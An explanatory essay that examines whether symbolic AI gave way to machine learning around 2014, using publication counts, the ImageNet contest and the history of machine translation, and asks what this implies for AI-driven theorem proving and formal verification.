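# Did symbolic AI give way to machine learning around 2014, and will formal verification follow?

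## The claim about 2014 and how to test it

Symbolic AI and machine learning are two ways to build an intelligent program. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules as symbols, and the program searches for what follows from them. In machine learning, the program instead adjusts a large set of numbers until its output fits a set of examples or earns a high score. Symbolic programs dominated AI research for decades from the 1950s. Machine learning programs now recognise photographs, translate text and answer questions in ordinary language. Learning took over faster in some fields than in others, and how much of the symbolic machinery remains also varies by field. People now cite this history in arguments about the future of mathematical proof.

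The argument comes from *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), a manifesto on AI safety by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. They proposed that powerful AI systems should run only if they carry a machine-checkable proof that they obey rules written by people. Building such a system takes four steps: discover the algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification. They thought machine learning already beat people at discovering algorithms for many tasks, which left writing the code and proving it correct as the hard part. People had done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with "gargantuan effort", and the plan needed AI to do such work fast and at scale.

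Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify code well enough without human help, and hoped that one soon would. In the next sentence, the one at issue here, they wrote that several AI fields dominated by "Good Old-Fashioned AI" were "ripe for transformation by machine learning around 2014", and that they suspected automated theorem proving "is in that pre-revolution stage right now".

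Their reasons mostly concerned search. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while checking any one candidate is quick. The checker for Metamath, a formal library of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. They argued that machine learning had already transformed other searches of this kind, and pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. They also expected language models to split a proof into subgoals. If each step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps has 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. Splitting it into two proofs of 20 steps leaves 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, about two million. This saving depends on guessing a good halfway point, which they hoped language models could do.

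In the same passage, however, Tegmark and Omohundro praise SAT solvers, symbolic programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, for doing "an excellent job" on exponentially large searches. So a huge search space is not enough by itself to show that machine learning will take over a field.

### What the sentence leaves open

Tegmark and Omohundro do not name the "several other AI fields" or cite a source for the year. Elsewhere in the manifesto they mention translation, image generation, Go and chess as places where learning had triumphed. Those are natural candidates, but the manifesto never makes the link. "Ripe for transformation" describes a field before it changes, and it is a much weaker claim than "replaced", because many of the older methods could survive a transformation. Tegmark and Omohundro liken theorem proving in 2023 to the other fields in 2014, so they place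 it before its transformation too.

They also give no date for full automation. To the objection that it might take decades, they reply that most researchers had expected GPT-4's abilities to take decades too, so nobody should dismiss an imminent breakthrough as impossible.

The claim about 2014 has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that machine learning was about to change these fields in some important way. The strong reading is that symbolic methods lost their place in them within a few years. The weak reading is hard to refute, since almost any field that uses computers has absorbed some machine learning since 2014. The strong reading could be shown to be false, and it would also tell us more about what to expect from formal verification. If learning merely joined the symbolic tools, we should expect, by analogy, theorem provers with better guidance. Something closer to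 the strong reading would have to be true for the analogy to support expecting AI that verifies large programs unaided.

The wording supports only the weak reading, though "revolution" suggests the strong one. The authors' plan also excludes total replacement in one respect, because AI would write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", which would remain a short program that people can read. They also expected that most of the verified systems people eventually deploy would not be neural networks, a view they called controversial.

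In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk soon after the manifesto, Tegmark extended the forecast to verifying code and to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. A year after the manifesto, Omohundro was still waiting for the forecast to come true. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that it "may be the enabling event". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point for mathematics in the summer of 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it notes that these are contest puzzles with known answers. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. So both mathematics and software verification did change after 2023.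 To judge whether this resembles what happened to other fields after 2014, we need to establish what happened to them, and first what "GOFAI" covers.

### GOFAI, with an example

The philosopher John Haugeland coined "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), he explained that GOFAI was founded on the idea that intelligence needs a lot of factual knowledge and a flexible ability to draw conclusions from it. Computers made this idea testable because they can manipulate any symbols under explicit rules, and formal logic works by manipulating symbols in this way.

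For example, suppose that everything in a shop is a book or a record, and that all books and records carry sales tax. A program must show that something in the shop carries tax. It assumes the opposite, that nothing does, so an arbitrary item *a* carries no tax, and looks for a contradiction. Its only rule, resolution, lets it infer "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". Books carry tax, so *a* is not a book. Everything is a book or a record, so *a* is a record. Records carry tax, so *a* carries tax, which contradicts the assumption.

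That takes eight lines, four given and four derived. The logical pattern comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), which also describes a program without a good strategy. That program combines every pair of lines, adds the results and starts again. It needs 21 lines for the same proof and derives the equivalent of "*a* carries tax" six times. The eight-line version follows one extra instruction, which is to always use the newest line. In research problems, where a derivation can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, the choice of what to combine next may decide whether the program ever finishes. In a classic prover, people write that strategy by hand, but a program could learn it from earlier proofs without changing the rule of inference.

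Haugeland chose the words "good old-fashioned" because the dominance of symbolic AI "had begun to wane" by the mid-1980s, almost thirty years before 2014. Difficulty with language was a large part of the reason. He cites Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 example of translating "The box was in the pen", which requires a program to work out that "pen" means a playpen and not a fountain pen. The program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it would still have to discover that size is the relevant fact. The number of combinations of facts to try soon explodes, and Haugeland called the results "never better than dismal".

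However, he had in mind the attempt to build general, human-like intelligence, and narrower symbolic programs may well have outlived it. Later usage is broader. Boden (2014), in the handbook chapter *GOFAI*, applies the label to classical, symbolic AI as a whole, and warns against treating it as the whole of AI. In her reading list she describes the 2010 edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as "weighted more heavily towards GOFAI". This gives some support to the idea that symbolic methods still had a large place in the discipline shortly before 2014, though a textbook's balance of chapters is weak evidence of what practitioners used in any one field. The broad sense is the useful one for testing the claim, so GOFAI here means AI built from hand-written symbols, rules and search, whether or not anyone meant it to think like a person.

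### Why "statistical" does not mean "symbolic"

A learned method is one whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters that a program has fitted to data or to reward. Deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, is the best-known kind today. An earlier generation of learned methods is usually called statistical. To translate the sentence about the pen, a symbolic system needs rules and stored facts about pens and boxes. A statistical system has no such rules and instead estimates, from a large collection of translated texts, how often "pen" corresponds to each foreign word and which phrases tend to occur together. A deep network also learns from translated texts, but it learns its own internal representation of the words, whereas the designers of a statistical system chose by hand what to count.

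The distinction matters because deep learning could have replaced either symbolic methods or earlier statistical ones. If a field had already moved from rules to statistics by 2014, neural networks replaced another learned method there, which tells us little about how symbolic methods fare against learning. Anyone who counts every method older than deep learning as symbolic will conclude that symbolic AI lost in every field.

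Tegmark and Omohundro use "GOFAI" loosely at least once, when they write that neural networks do worse than "GOFAI methods" at low-dimensional interpolation, which means estimating a function of few variables between known points. They cite Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022). *Precision Machine Learning* compares neural networks with linear simplex interpolation, a method that joins known points with flat pieces. Simplex interpolation did better on low-dimensional problems because it placed the corners of those pieces better, though networks could sometimes do better by finding modular structure in the data. Simplex interpolation is old-fashioned, but it fits numbers to data and has no rules about symbols and no search through inferences. If Tegmark and Omohundro meant the term this loosely when they wrote about 2014, their claim is easier to defend and bears less on theorem proving, where the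 established programs are symbolic.

### Theorem proving and formal verification

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement without human help. It starts from assumptions and applies fixed rules of deduction until it finds a proof, shows that none exists, or runs out of time or memory.

Formal verification uses machine-checked reasoning to prove that a program or circuit meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, a program or circuit proven to meet it can still behave incorrectly.

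*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, includes the example of a program that looks for a number in a list. A specification might require that any position the program returns holds the number, and that the program reports failure only if the number is absent. The implementation is the loop that runs through the list. The proof shows that the loop meets the specification for every possible list, which no finite set of tests could do. It may need extra instructions in the code that guide the prover and have no effect when the program runs.

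Theorem proving and software verification overlap, since a theorem prover can supply the proof, but success in one need not carry over to the other. Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence is about theorem proving, though they use it to support a hope about software. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article from late 2026, Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to do mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first specify how it should behave. A revolution in mathematical proof could therefore arrive well before the revolution in software verification that the manifesto depends on.

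### Four measures, and a meaning for "abrupt"

To say that learning displaced a symbolic method can mean several things, and it helps to measure them separately.

The best result on a field's standard test, often an annual competition, is the easiest evidence to put a date on. It shows what a method can do under common rules. It can also mislead, because organisers change the rules, entrants use unequal hardware, and a winning program may be too slow or too specialised for anyone to use.

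The share of new publications shows what researchers are working on. Researchers can publish many papers on a fashionable method before it works and stop publishing on a mature one that engineers still rely on, so a fall in publications is poor evidence that a method has failed.

Deployed systems, the programs that companies and engineers run, change slowly, partly because replacing working software costs money. Firms also do not always reveal what is inside their products. Still, if a symbolic program remains in heavy use many years after a learned rival appeared, the most likely explanation is that it does something the rival does not.

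The remaining measure is which component of the system is learned. It matters most for hybrids, in which a learned part proposes or ranks steps and a symbolic part searches, executes or checks them. A clear example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a formal language for proofs, far too long for any person to check. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in it after running the code through Lean's checker. A learned model helped to find the proof, and a small symbolic program called the kernel, which applies fixed logical rules,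 established that it was valid. Judging by the result alone would count the case simply as a success for learning.

The strong reading also needs a definition of "within a few years". Here, a change counts as abrupt if learned methods come to lead a field generally within about three years of their first clear win on its standard test. This threshold was chosen for the comparison, not derived from the history. A ten-year limit would include almost any change. Three years allows two or three rounds of an annual competition, enough to rule out a fluke, and is short enough that a student who began a doctorate on the older method might have had to change course before finishing.

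The three years are counted from a learned method's first clear win, whatever year that was, so we can judge how fast a field changed separately from when it changed. A field that changed abruptly in 2005 or 2020 would support the idea of sudden revolutions but count against 2014 as the date. If a learned method first won less than three years ago and symbolic programs still lead overall, the field is undecided until the three years have passed.

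## What publication and citation counts say about the date

Publication and citation counts track AI as a whole by date, but they are easy to misread because at least three changes overlap in them. Expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules, went out of favour. Statistical learning grew, followed later by deep learning. Only the first change is a decline of symbolic AI. If symbolic AI gave way to deep learning around 2014, that decline should have happened close to the rise of deep learning.

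### Neural networks against symbols

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of AI, gives the most direct comparison of the two sides. Two searches of Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, returned 65,522 "symbolic" publications and 106,278 "connectionist" ones in February 2018. Connectionism is an older name for work with neural networks.

Cardon and colleagues searched mostly for the names of techniques and tools. They put a publication in the symbolic collection if its record contained a term such as "expert system", "knowledge representation", "logic programming" or "theorem prover", or named the programming language Lisp or Prolog. Terms for the connectionist collection included "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "deep learning" and "autoencoder". They paired ambiguous words with a second term, so "planning" counted only alongside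 "logic", and "CNN", which is also a television channel, only alongside "neural network".

These choices limit what the count can detect. Neither list includes support vector machines, Bayesian networks or hidden Markov models, so the count leaves out much of the statistical learning that came between rules and deep learning. It also leaves out papers that used "neural network" without "artificial", "deep" or another listed term, so it probably understates connectionist work in the 1990s. The symbolic list includes "theorem prover", which does not match papers that use only "theorem proving", and it has no term for satisfiability, proof assistants or formal verification. The count therefore includes little of the work that matters most for Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast.

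The main chart covers 1935 to 2005 and plots the number of publications cited in the connectionist collection divided by the number cited in the symbolic collection. Cardon and colleagues adjust both numbers for the total size of Web of Science, but that total cancels out of the ratio. In an invented example, the symbolic number doubles from 100 to 200 while the connectionist number grows from 50 to 400. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 2, so symbolic AI appears to have lost its lead even though its number doubled.

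By this measure, neural networks led in the early days of computing, and symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Neural networks were clearly dominant again from the mid-1990s, almost twenty years before 2014. The series ends in 2005, so it does not cover 2014.

The chart starts long before anyone wrote about expert systems or deep learning, so it presumably places older works at their own dates and counts them because later papers in the two collections cite them. If so, the ratio partly measures hindsight. The searches took place in 2018, well into the deep learning boom, so some of the connectionist lead in the 1990s may reflect what researchers after 2012 thought worth citing. Other evidence does suggest that neural network research was growing early. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites a 1999 study by Guice in which publications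 on neural networks rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990.

"Dominant" is also hard to reconcile with *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, where the historian Thomas Haigh reports that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s. Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, gave them one chapter out of 27. Haigh's account and the one based on Web of Science can both be right, because they describe different groups of people. Web of Science covers all disciplines, and much of the revival of neural networks took place in engineering and psychology, outside the leading AI departments. The two communities stayed apart for a long time. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

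So neural networks could lead a count across all disciplines while most people who called their work AI were using other methods. The mid-1990s crossover is therefore weak evidence that anyone had replaced a symbolic program with a neural network. A citation shows only that one author mentioned another's work, perhaps to criticize it.

### The fall of expert systems

Symbolic AI suffered its clearest loss of money and standing in the late 1980s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes what happened. The most famous commercial expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into configurations the factory could build. It started with 480 rules, and the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert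 systems. Other firms that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, and few could afford to.

Government funding followed a similar pattern. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a large programme called Strategic Computing, assuming that expert systems, vision and language understanding were ready for large-scale use. It gave up the programme's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987, and its leaders later redirected computing research towards high-performance numerical work.

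The computer scientist Henry Kautz uses almost the same date. In lecture slides, Kautz (2024) places AI's "second winter" between 1988 and 2011 and lists three causes: the cost of maintaining expert systems, the collapse of the market for specialised AI workstations, and the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme built around the logic language Prolog. He does not list competition from a learned method. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds technical faults, including unreliable answers at the edge of a system's knowledge and an inability to learn. Expert systems seem to have disappointed their buyers before a learned replacement was ready, rather than lost to a better method.

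Conference attendance is a rough measure of AI's decline and recovery. According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By then the community had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* gives 27,396 attendees at six of the largest conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21% a year since 2011, which is nearly a fourfold increase over seven years. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how the researchers who remained around 1999 divided between symbolic and statistical methods.

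AI's prestige also fell. After 1994, work on AI did not win the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, again until 2011. References to AI in a large collection of English texts were less than a third as frequent in 2010 as at their peak. Haigh warns that this picture may be too Anglo-American, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

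Senator's counts of paper titles suggest that firms went on deploying expert systems after researchers had lost interest. At the first conference of the American AI association, AAAI, in 1980, eight titles contained the word "expert". Between 1989 and 1996, expert systems no longer appeared in the titles at that conference. But its sister conference, which in those years accepted only applications already in use, still had the word in 8 of 21 titles in 1991 and in 4 of 18 in 1996. These numbers are small and vary from year to year.

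Many of the rules then survived under other names. Senator describes how rule-based processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, and Haigh notes that software developers in the 1990s relabelled the same basic idea "business logic". A search for the phrase "expert system" misses these later uses.

The same caution applies to *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022), which covers 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022. It groups topics that tended to occur in the same papers, then scores each group, or theme, on centrality (how relevant it is to the wider field) and density (how well developed it is). A theme with low scores on both is either emerging or declining, and only its history shows which. Expert systems are classed as declining in all seven periods, starting with 1990–94, so their decline began before the period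 the data cover, which fits a collapse in the late 1980s. But the label describes a theme's position relative to others, so the number of papers on expert systems did not necessarily fall from one period to the next.

Belfiore and colleagues also found a separate theme for reasoning, which includes logic programming and multi-agent systems. It scored above average on both scales from 1995 to 2004, well after the market for expert systems had collapsed, but is absent from their results from 2005 on. The exact year it disappears deserves little weight, because their software returned only six to nine themes per period and sometimes lost one for technical reasons. Even so, a substantial part of symbolic research lasted at least a decade longer than expert systems.

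### From rules to probabilities

While expert systems were failing, AI researchers were taking up probability. Haigh gives much of the credit to Judea Pearl, whose 1988 book set out Bayesian networks. These networks connect beliefs to observations and revise the estimates as new data arrive. Stuart Russell recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted the probabilistic approach "within just a few years". The break with symbolic AI was only partial, because Pearl imagined that the networks would still contain logical relationships defined by human experts. Adopting probability therefore did not always mean adopting machine learning.

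The vocabulary of research papers changed somewhat later. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an article in MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in every abstract in the AI section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, up to November 2018. The largest shift was away from knowledge-based systems by the early 2000s. Among the hundred most common words, those related to such systems, like "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that rose fastest. Hao attributes the shift to the excessive number of rules a useful system needed, and to machine learning offering a way to extract them from data.

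The archive's AI section begins in 1993, so it misses the boom in expert systems and the start of their decline. Hao points out that it also holds only a fraction of the research done in any year. Single words can be ambiguous too, since "network" might refer to a neural network or to one of Pearl's Bayesian networks.

"Constraint" is the more instructive case because the symbolic methods it refers to did well. A constraint satisfaction problem asks for values that meet a set of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at the same hour. Haigh reports that AI journals were publishing a growing amount of work on these problems by the early 2000s, and that this work produced techniques with broad industrial uses. Yet "constraint" was among the words that declined most in Hao's count. A symbolic method's share of AI research can shrink because other kinds of research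 grow faster, even while the method improves and finds new users.

### Deep learning after 2012

Hao treats the rise of neural networks as a separate, later event. Through the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed with Bayesian networks, support vector machines, Markov methods and evolutionary algorithms, and none stayed dominant. Neural networks' share of papers began to rise in the early 2010s, and Hao identifies the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest as the turning point. Most of the competing methods were also machine learning methods, so for AI as a whole, the change nearest to 2014 was mainly from one kind of machine learning to another.

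Results from Belfiore and colleagues support nearly the same date. Deep learning first appears in 2010–14 as a niche theme, well developed but of interest to few researchers, and becomes both central and well developed in 2015–19. Because they group papers into five-year periods, they cannot separate 2012 from 2014. Their selection of papers also favors machine learning, because a paper had to mention "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science" to qualify. A theorem-proving study that used none of these phrases would be missing.

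The largest count is the least informative about symbolic AI. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched for 255 terms in publications from all the sciences between 1990 and 2025 and found 4.9 million matching publications. The number grew steadily until about 2015, then accelerated sharply. Between 1990–2015 and 2016–2025, deep learning's share of publications rose across fields, while the shares of data mining, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic fell. The shares of linear and logistic regression, which are classical statistical methods, also fell in most fields, but held steady or rose slightly in the social sciences and humanities.

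Méndez Isla and colleagues chose 2015 as the dividing line, so the comparison cannot by itself establish that year as the turning point, although their yearly figures show deep learning growing rapidly after it. Their list of terms has no branch for symbolic AI, so they could not have detected expert systems or theorem provers losing ground, and the main methods they did find losing ground are statistical. They also studied the spread of methods across science as a whole, with medicine accounting for 15% of the papers. Methods take time to spread from computer science to other fields, which may explain why their date is a little later than Hao's.

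The recent arrival of large language models was more sudden than any change in these counts. Senator found that one AAAI title mentioned them in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

### Which date each source supports

| Source | Decline of expert systems | Rise of statistical learning | Rise of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications of the ACM (Haigh) | Late 1980s | Late 1980s to mid-1990s | From 2012 |
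| Kautz | From 1988 | No date | From 2012 |
| Senator | Late 1980s | Late 1980s to 2000s | From 2012 |
| Cardon and colleagues | Symbolic lead ends in the early to mid-1990s | Largely outside the search terms | Neural networks lead from the mid-1990s; series ends in 2005 |
| Belfiore and colleagues | Already under way in 1990–94 | No single date | 2015–19 |
| Hao | By the early 2000s | Late 1990s and early 2000s | Early 2010s |
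| Méndez Isla and colleagues | Not counted | Steady growth from 1990 | After 2015 |

The dates for expert systems differ partly because the sources measure different things. Funding shifted first, and the vocabulary of research papers followed over the next decade. Even the latest date for expert systems is about ten years before 2014. The dates for deep learning cluster between 2012 and 2015, except for Cardon and colleagues' crossover, which concerns all kinds of neural networks. So 2014 is a reasonable date for the arrival of deep learning in AI as a whole, but a poor one for the fall of symbolic AI.

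These totals could still hide fields that relied on symbolic programs until 2014 and then changed quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and finds large differences between subfields. For instance, computer vision had the greatest academic influence, while research on the web and information retrieval had the closest ties to industry. The paper measures citations, collaboration and authorship, but does not record whether each method was symbolic or learned. Its five subfields are general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and the web with information retrieval, so theorem proving and formal verification have no category of their own.

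## Image recognition and machine translation

A date around 2014 fits both image recognition and machine translation well. In both fields, deep learning was marginal at the start of 2012 and the leading method by the end of 2016. The timing is easy to establish because researchers tested their programs on shared data. Records of these tests also describe the programs that deep learning beat, most of which were statistical.

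### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by hand into categories. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, then submitted the programs' answers for new, unlabelled photographs.

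Each test photograph had one correct label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only if none of the five matched the label. The share of pictures with such an error is the top-5 error rate. The organisers also tried two other measures. One counted only the first guess, and the other gave a larger penalty for mistaking a dog for a container ship than for confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order.

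The best programs in the first two contests worked in stages. They first computed "features", numbers that describe small patches of the picture. A popular method called SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes around a point, so the numbers stay much the same if the object is bigger or tilted. The programs then combined the descriptions of many patches into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Finally, a support vector machine, a statistical method, learned from the labelled examples to separate the lists for strawberries from all the others. People designed the features, and most of the learning took place in the last stage. A team led by the company NEC won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%.

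In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, now usually called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It worked from the red, green and blue values of the pixels, without hand-designed features. A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers across the picture and multiplies each grid by the pixels under it, which lets it detect the same pattern anywhere. The next layer does the same with the output of the first, so later layers can respond to more complicated patterns. Training sets the numbers in the grids, so the network learns its own features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five such layers and 60 million adjustable numbers.

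AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. To estimate how much chance affected these results, Russakovsky and colleagues randomly resampled the test pictures thousands of times. AlexNet's error rate stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% in 99.9% of the samples, and the runner-up's was always well above that range.

Comparisons with 2010 and 2011 are rougher because the organisers replaced some categories in each of the following years. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their network on the 2010 contest data. Its error rate was 17.0% according to their paper and 18.9% according to the abstract on the conference's website. Both figures are far below that year's winning error rate of 28.2%, so easier categories cannot explain the gain.

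| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features and a support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features and support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Several very deep convolutional networks, combined | 3.57% |

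The other entrants switched to deep convolutional networks within one or two years, which is under the three-year limit for an abrupt change. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did.

Detection, the task of finding every object in a picture, changed slightly later. The University of Amsterdam won the first detection contest in 2013 with hand-designed colour features, using a convolutional network only to rescore the results. Its system scored 22.6% on a measure that rewards finding objects without false alarms. A year later Google's team won with 43.9%, and by then convolutional networks dominated this task too. Some of that gain came from extra training data. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that each addition was worth between one and four points, so better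 methods would account for most of the increase.

He, Zhang and colleagues won the 2015 contest with networks of up to 152 layers, called ResNets, which they described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). ResNet was probably the first contest winner to beat the human error rate, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts at about 5%. The textbook calls ResNet the first program to do so, but *Deep Image* (2015) lists two earlier results from outside the contest, 4.94% and 4.82%, both from February 2015. According to the textbook, the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error had fallen to 2.25%.

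AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* notes that the human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, the better-performing annotator, so it deserves some caution. The average also hides large differences between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. Programs got every picture right in 121 of the 1,000 categories, but only 59% right in the hardest one, and they had particular trouble with objects such as hooks and water bottles.

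### How big a jump AlexNet was

In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the research group AI Impacts examined whether AlexNet broke the earlier trend. The group measured the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and looked for jumps of more than ten years.

The winning error rates are enough to reproduce the result. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and at that pace it would have reached 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which is 7 points lower, or about three extra years of progress at the earlier pace.

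Percentage points may be the wrong unit, though, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving as equal, and got four years. It got six years using 1 divided by the error rate. None of these results exceeds ten years, so AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of the size it was looking for.

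This verdict rests on a trend defined by only two earlier contests, and the categories changed between them. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the yearly improvement would have been half as large, and AlexNet's jump in percentage points would come out at almost eight years instead of three. The safest conclusion is that AlexNet was several years ahead of a trend that can't be measured well.

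AI Impacts measured the size of the jump, not how quickly other researchers adopted the method. A lead of perhaps three to six years was enough to make nearly the whole field switch within two years. So a learned method could displace the established programs in another field without first producing a result that looks decades ahead of its time.

### What AlexNet replaced

The researchers who lost in 2012 were not defending symbolic AI. Cardon and colleagues interviewed a computer vision researcher who recalled the announcement, though with slightly different losing error rates from the official results. The researcher described roughly ten years of careful refinement as more or less discarded. But the people who had done that work "weren't exactly formal logic people". They believed that a researcher should understand each feature and be able to explain why it was there, and a network with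 tens of millions of fitted numbers went against that belief.

The image recognition systems before AlexNet were statistical, with some hand-made parts, and it was mostly those parts that disappeared after 2012. The hand-designed features resembled GOFAI in that people supplied them, and AlexNet did replace this human design with learning. But SIFT is a formula for summarising pixels, with no symbols that stand for strawberries or dogs, no rules about them, and no search through inferences. A classifier fitted to labelled examples decided whether a picture showed a strawberry.

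ImageNet's organisers used hand-written symbolic knowledge to prepare the data. They took the categories from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English nouns. For the detection contest, they also wrote a tree of questions for the workers who labelled the pictures. A worker who answered "no" to "is there an animal in the image?" was not asked about mammals or cats. Russakovsky and colleagues report that building this tree was "surprisingly time-consuming". The network trained on the labels contained neither the tree nor the hierarchy.

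### Translation moves from rules to statistics

Machine translation changed twice, and only the first change removed symbolic programs. A rule-based translator, such as SYSTRAN's, analyses a sentence with a hand-written dictionary and grammar. It then applies more hand-written rules to choose and order the words of the translation.

Around 1990, researchers at IBM proposed estimating translations from a large body of text that already existed in two languages. Suppose the program has to translate an English sentence *e* into French. It looks for the French sentence *f* that gives the highest value of

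P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*).

The first factor is the probability that *f* occurs in French, which the program estimates from French text alone. The second is the probability that the English version of *f* is *e*, which it estimates from the paired texts. By Bayes' rule, the *f* that maximises their product is the most probable translation of *e*.

Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen shows how this works. In French, a fountain pen is "stylo" and a playpen is "parc", which also means "park". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the pen" is fifty times as likely to be the English for "le stylo" as for "le parc", but that "dans le parc" is a thousand times as common in French as "dans le stylo". Multiplying the two factors favours "parc", the right answer, by twenty to one. The program chooses correctly mainly because French people often write about being in parks, and it has learned nothing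 about the sizes of boxes and pens.

Later systems translated short phrases instead of single words. The survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes how these phrase-based systems calculate the probability of a translation from the probabilities of matching phrases in the two languages.

The change from rules to statistics took a long time to reach the public. Google's translation service used SYSTRAN's software until the mid-2000s, about fifteen years after IBM's proposal, and then moved to its own statistical system. Researchers seem to have switched earlier. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) says that statistical translation had been dominant "for decades". The fifteen years also probably overstate how long the change took by the measure used for ImageNet, because they count from a proposal rather than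 from a first clear win on a standard test. Still, no part of this first change seems to have been as fast as the two-year switch in image recognition.

### Neural networks enter translation

The second change is easier to follow because several research groups reported results on the same test, the 2014 English-to-French test from WMT. WMT is an annual workshop on machine translation that publishes texts and runs a contest. The usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a program's translation shares with a human one, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

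Neural networks first appeared as a component of statistical systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) began with Moses, a phrase-based translation program, which scored 33.3 with its default settings. Adding a neural network that scored pairs of phrases raised the result to about 34.5.

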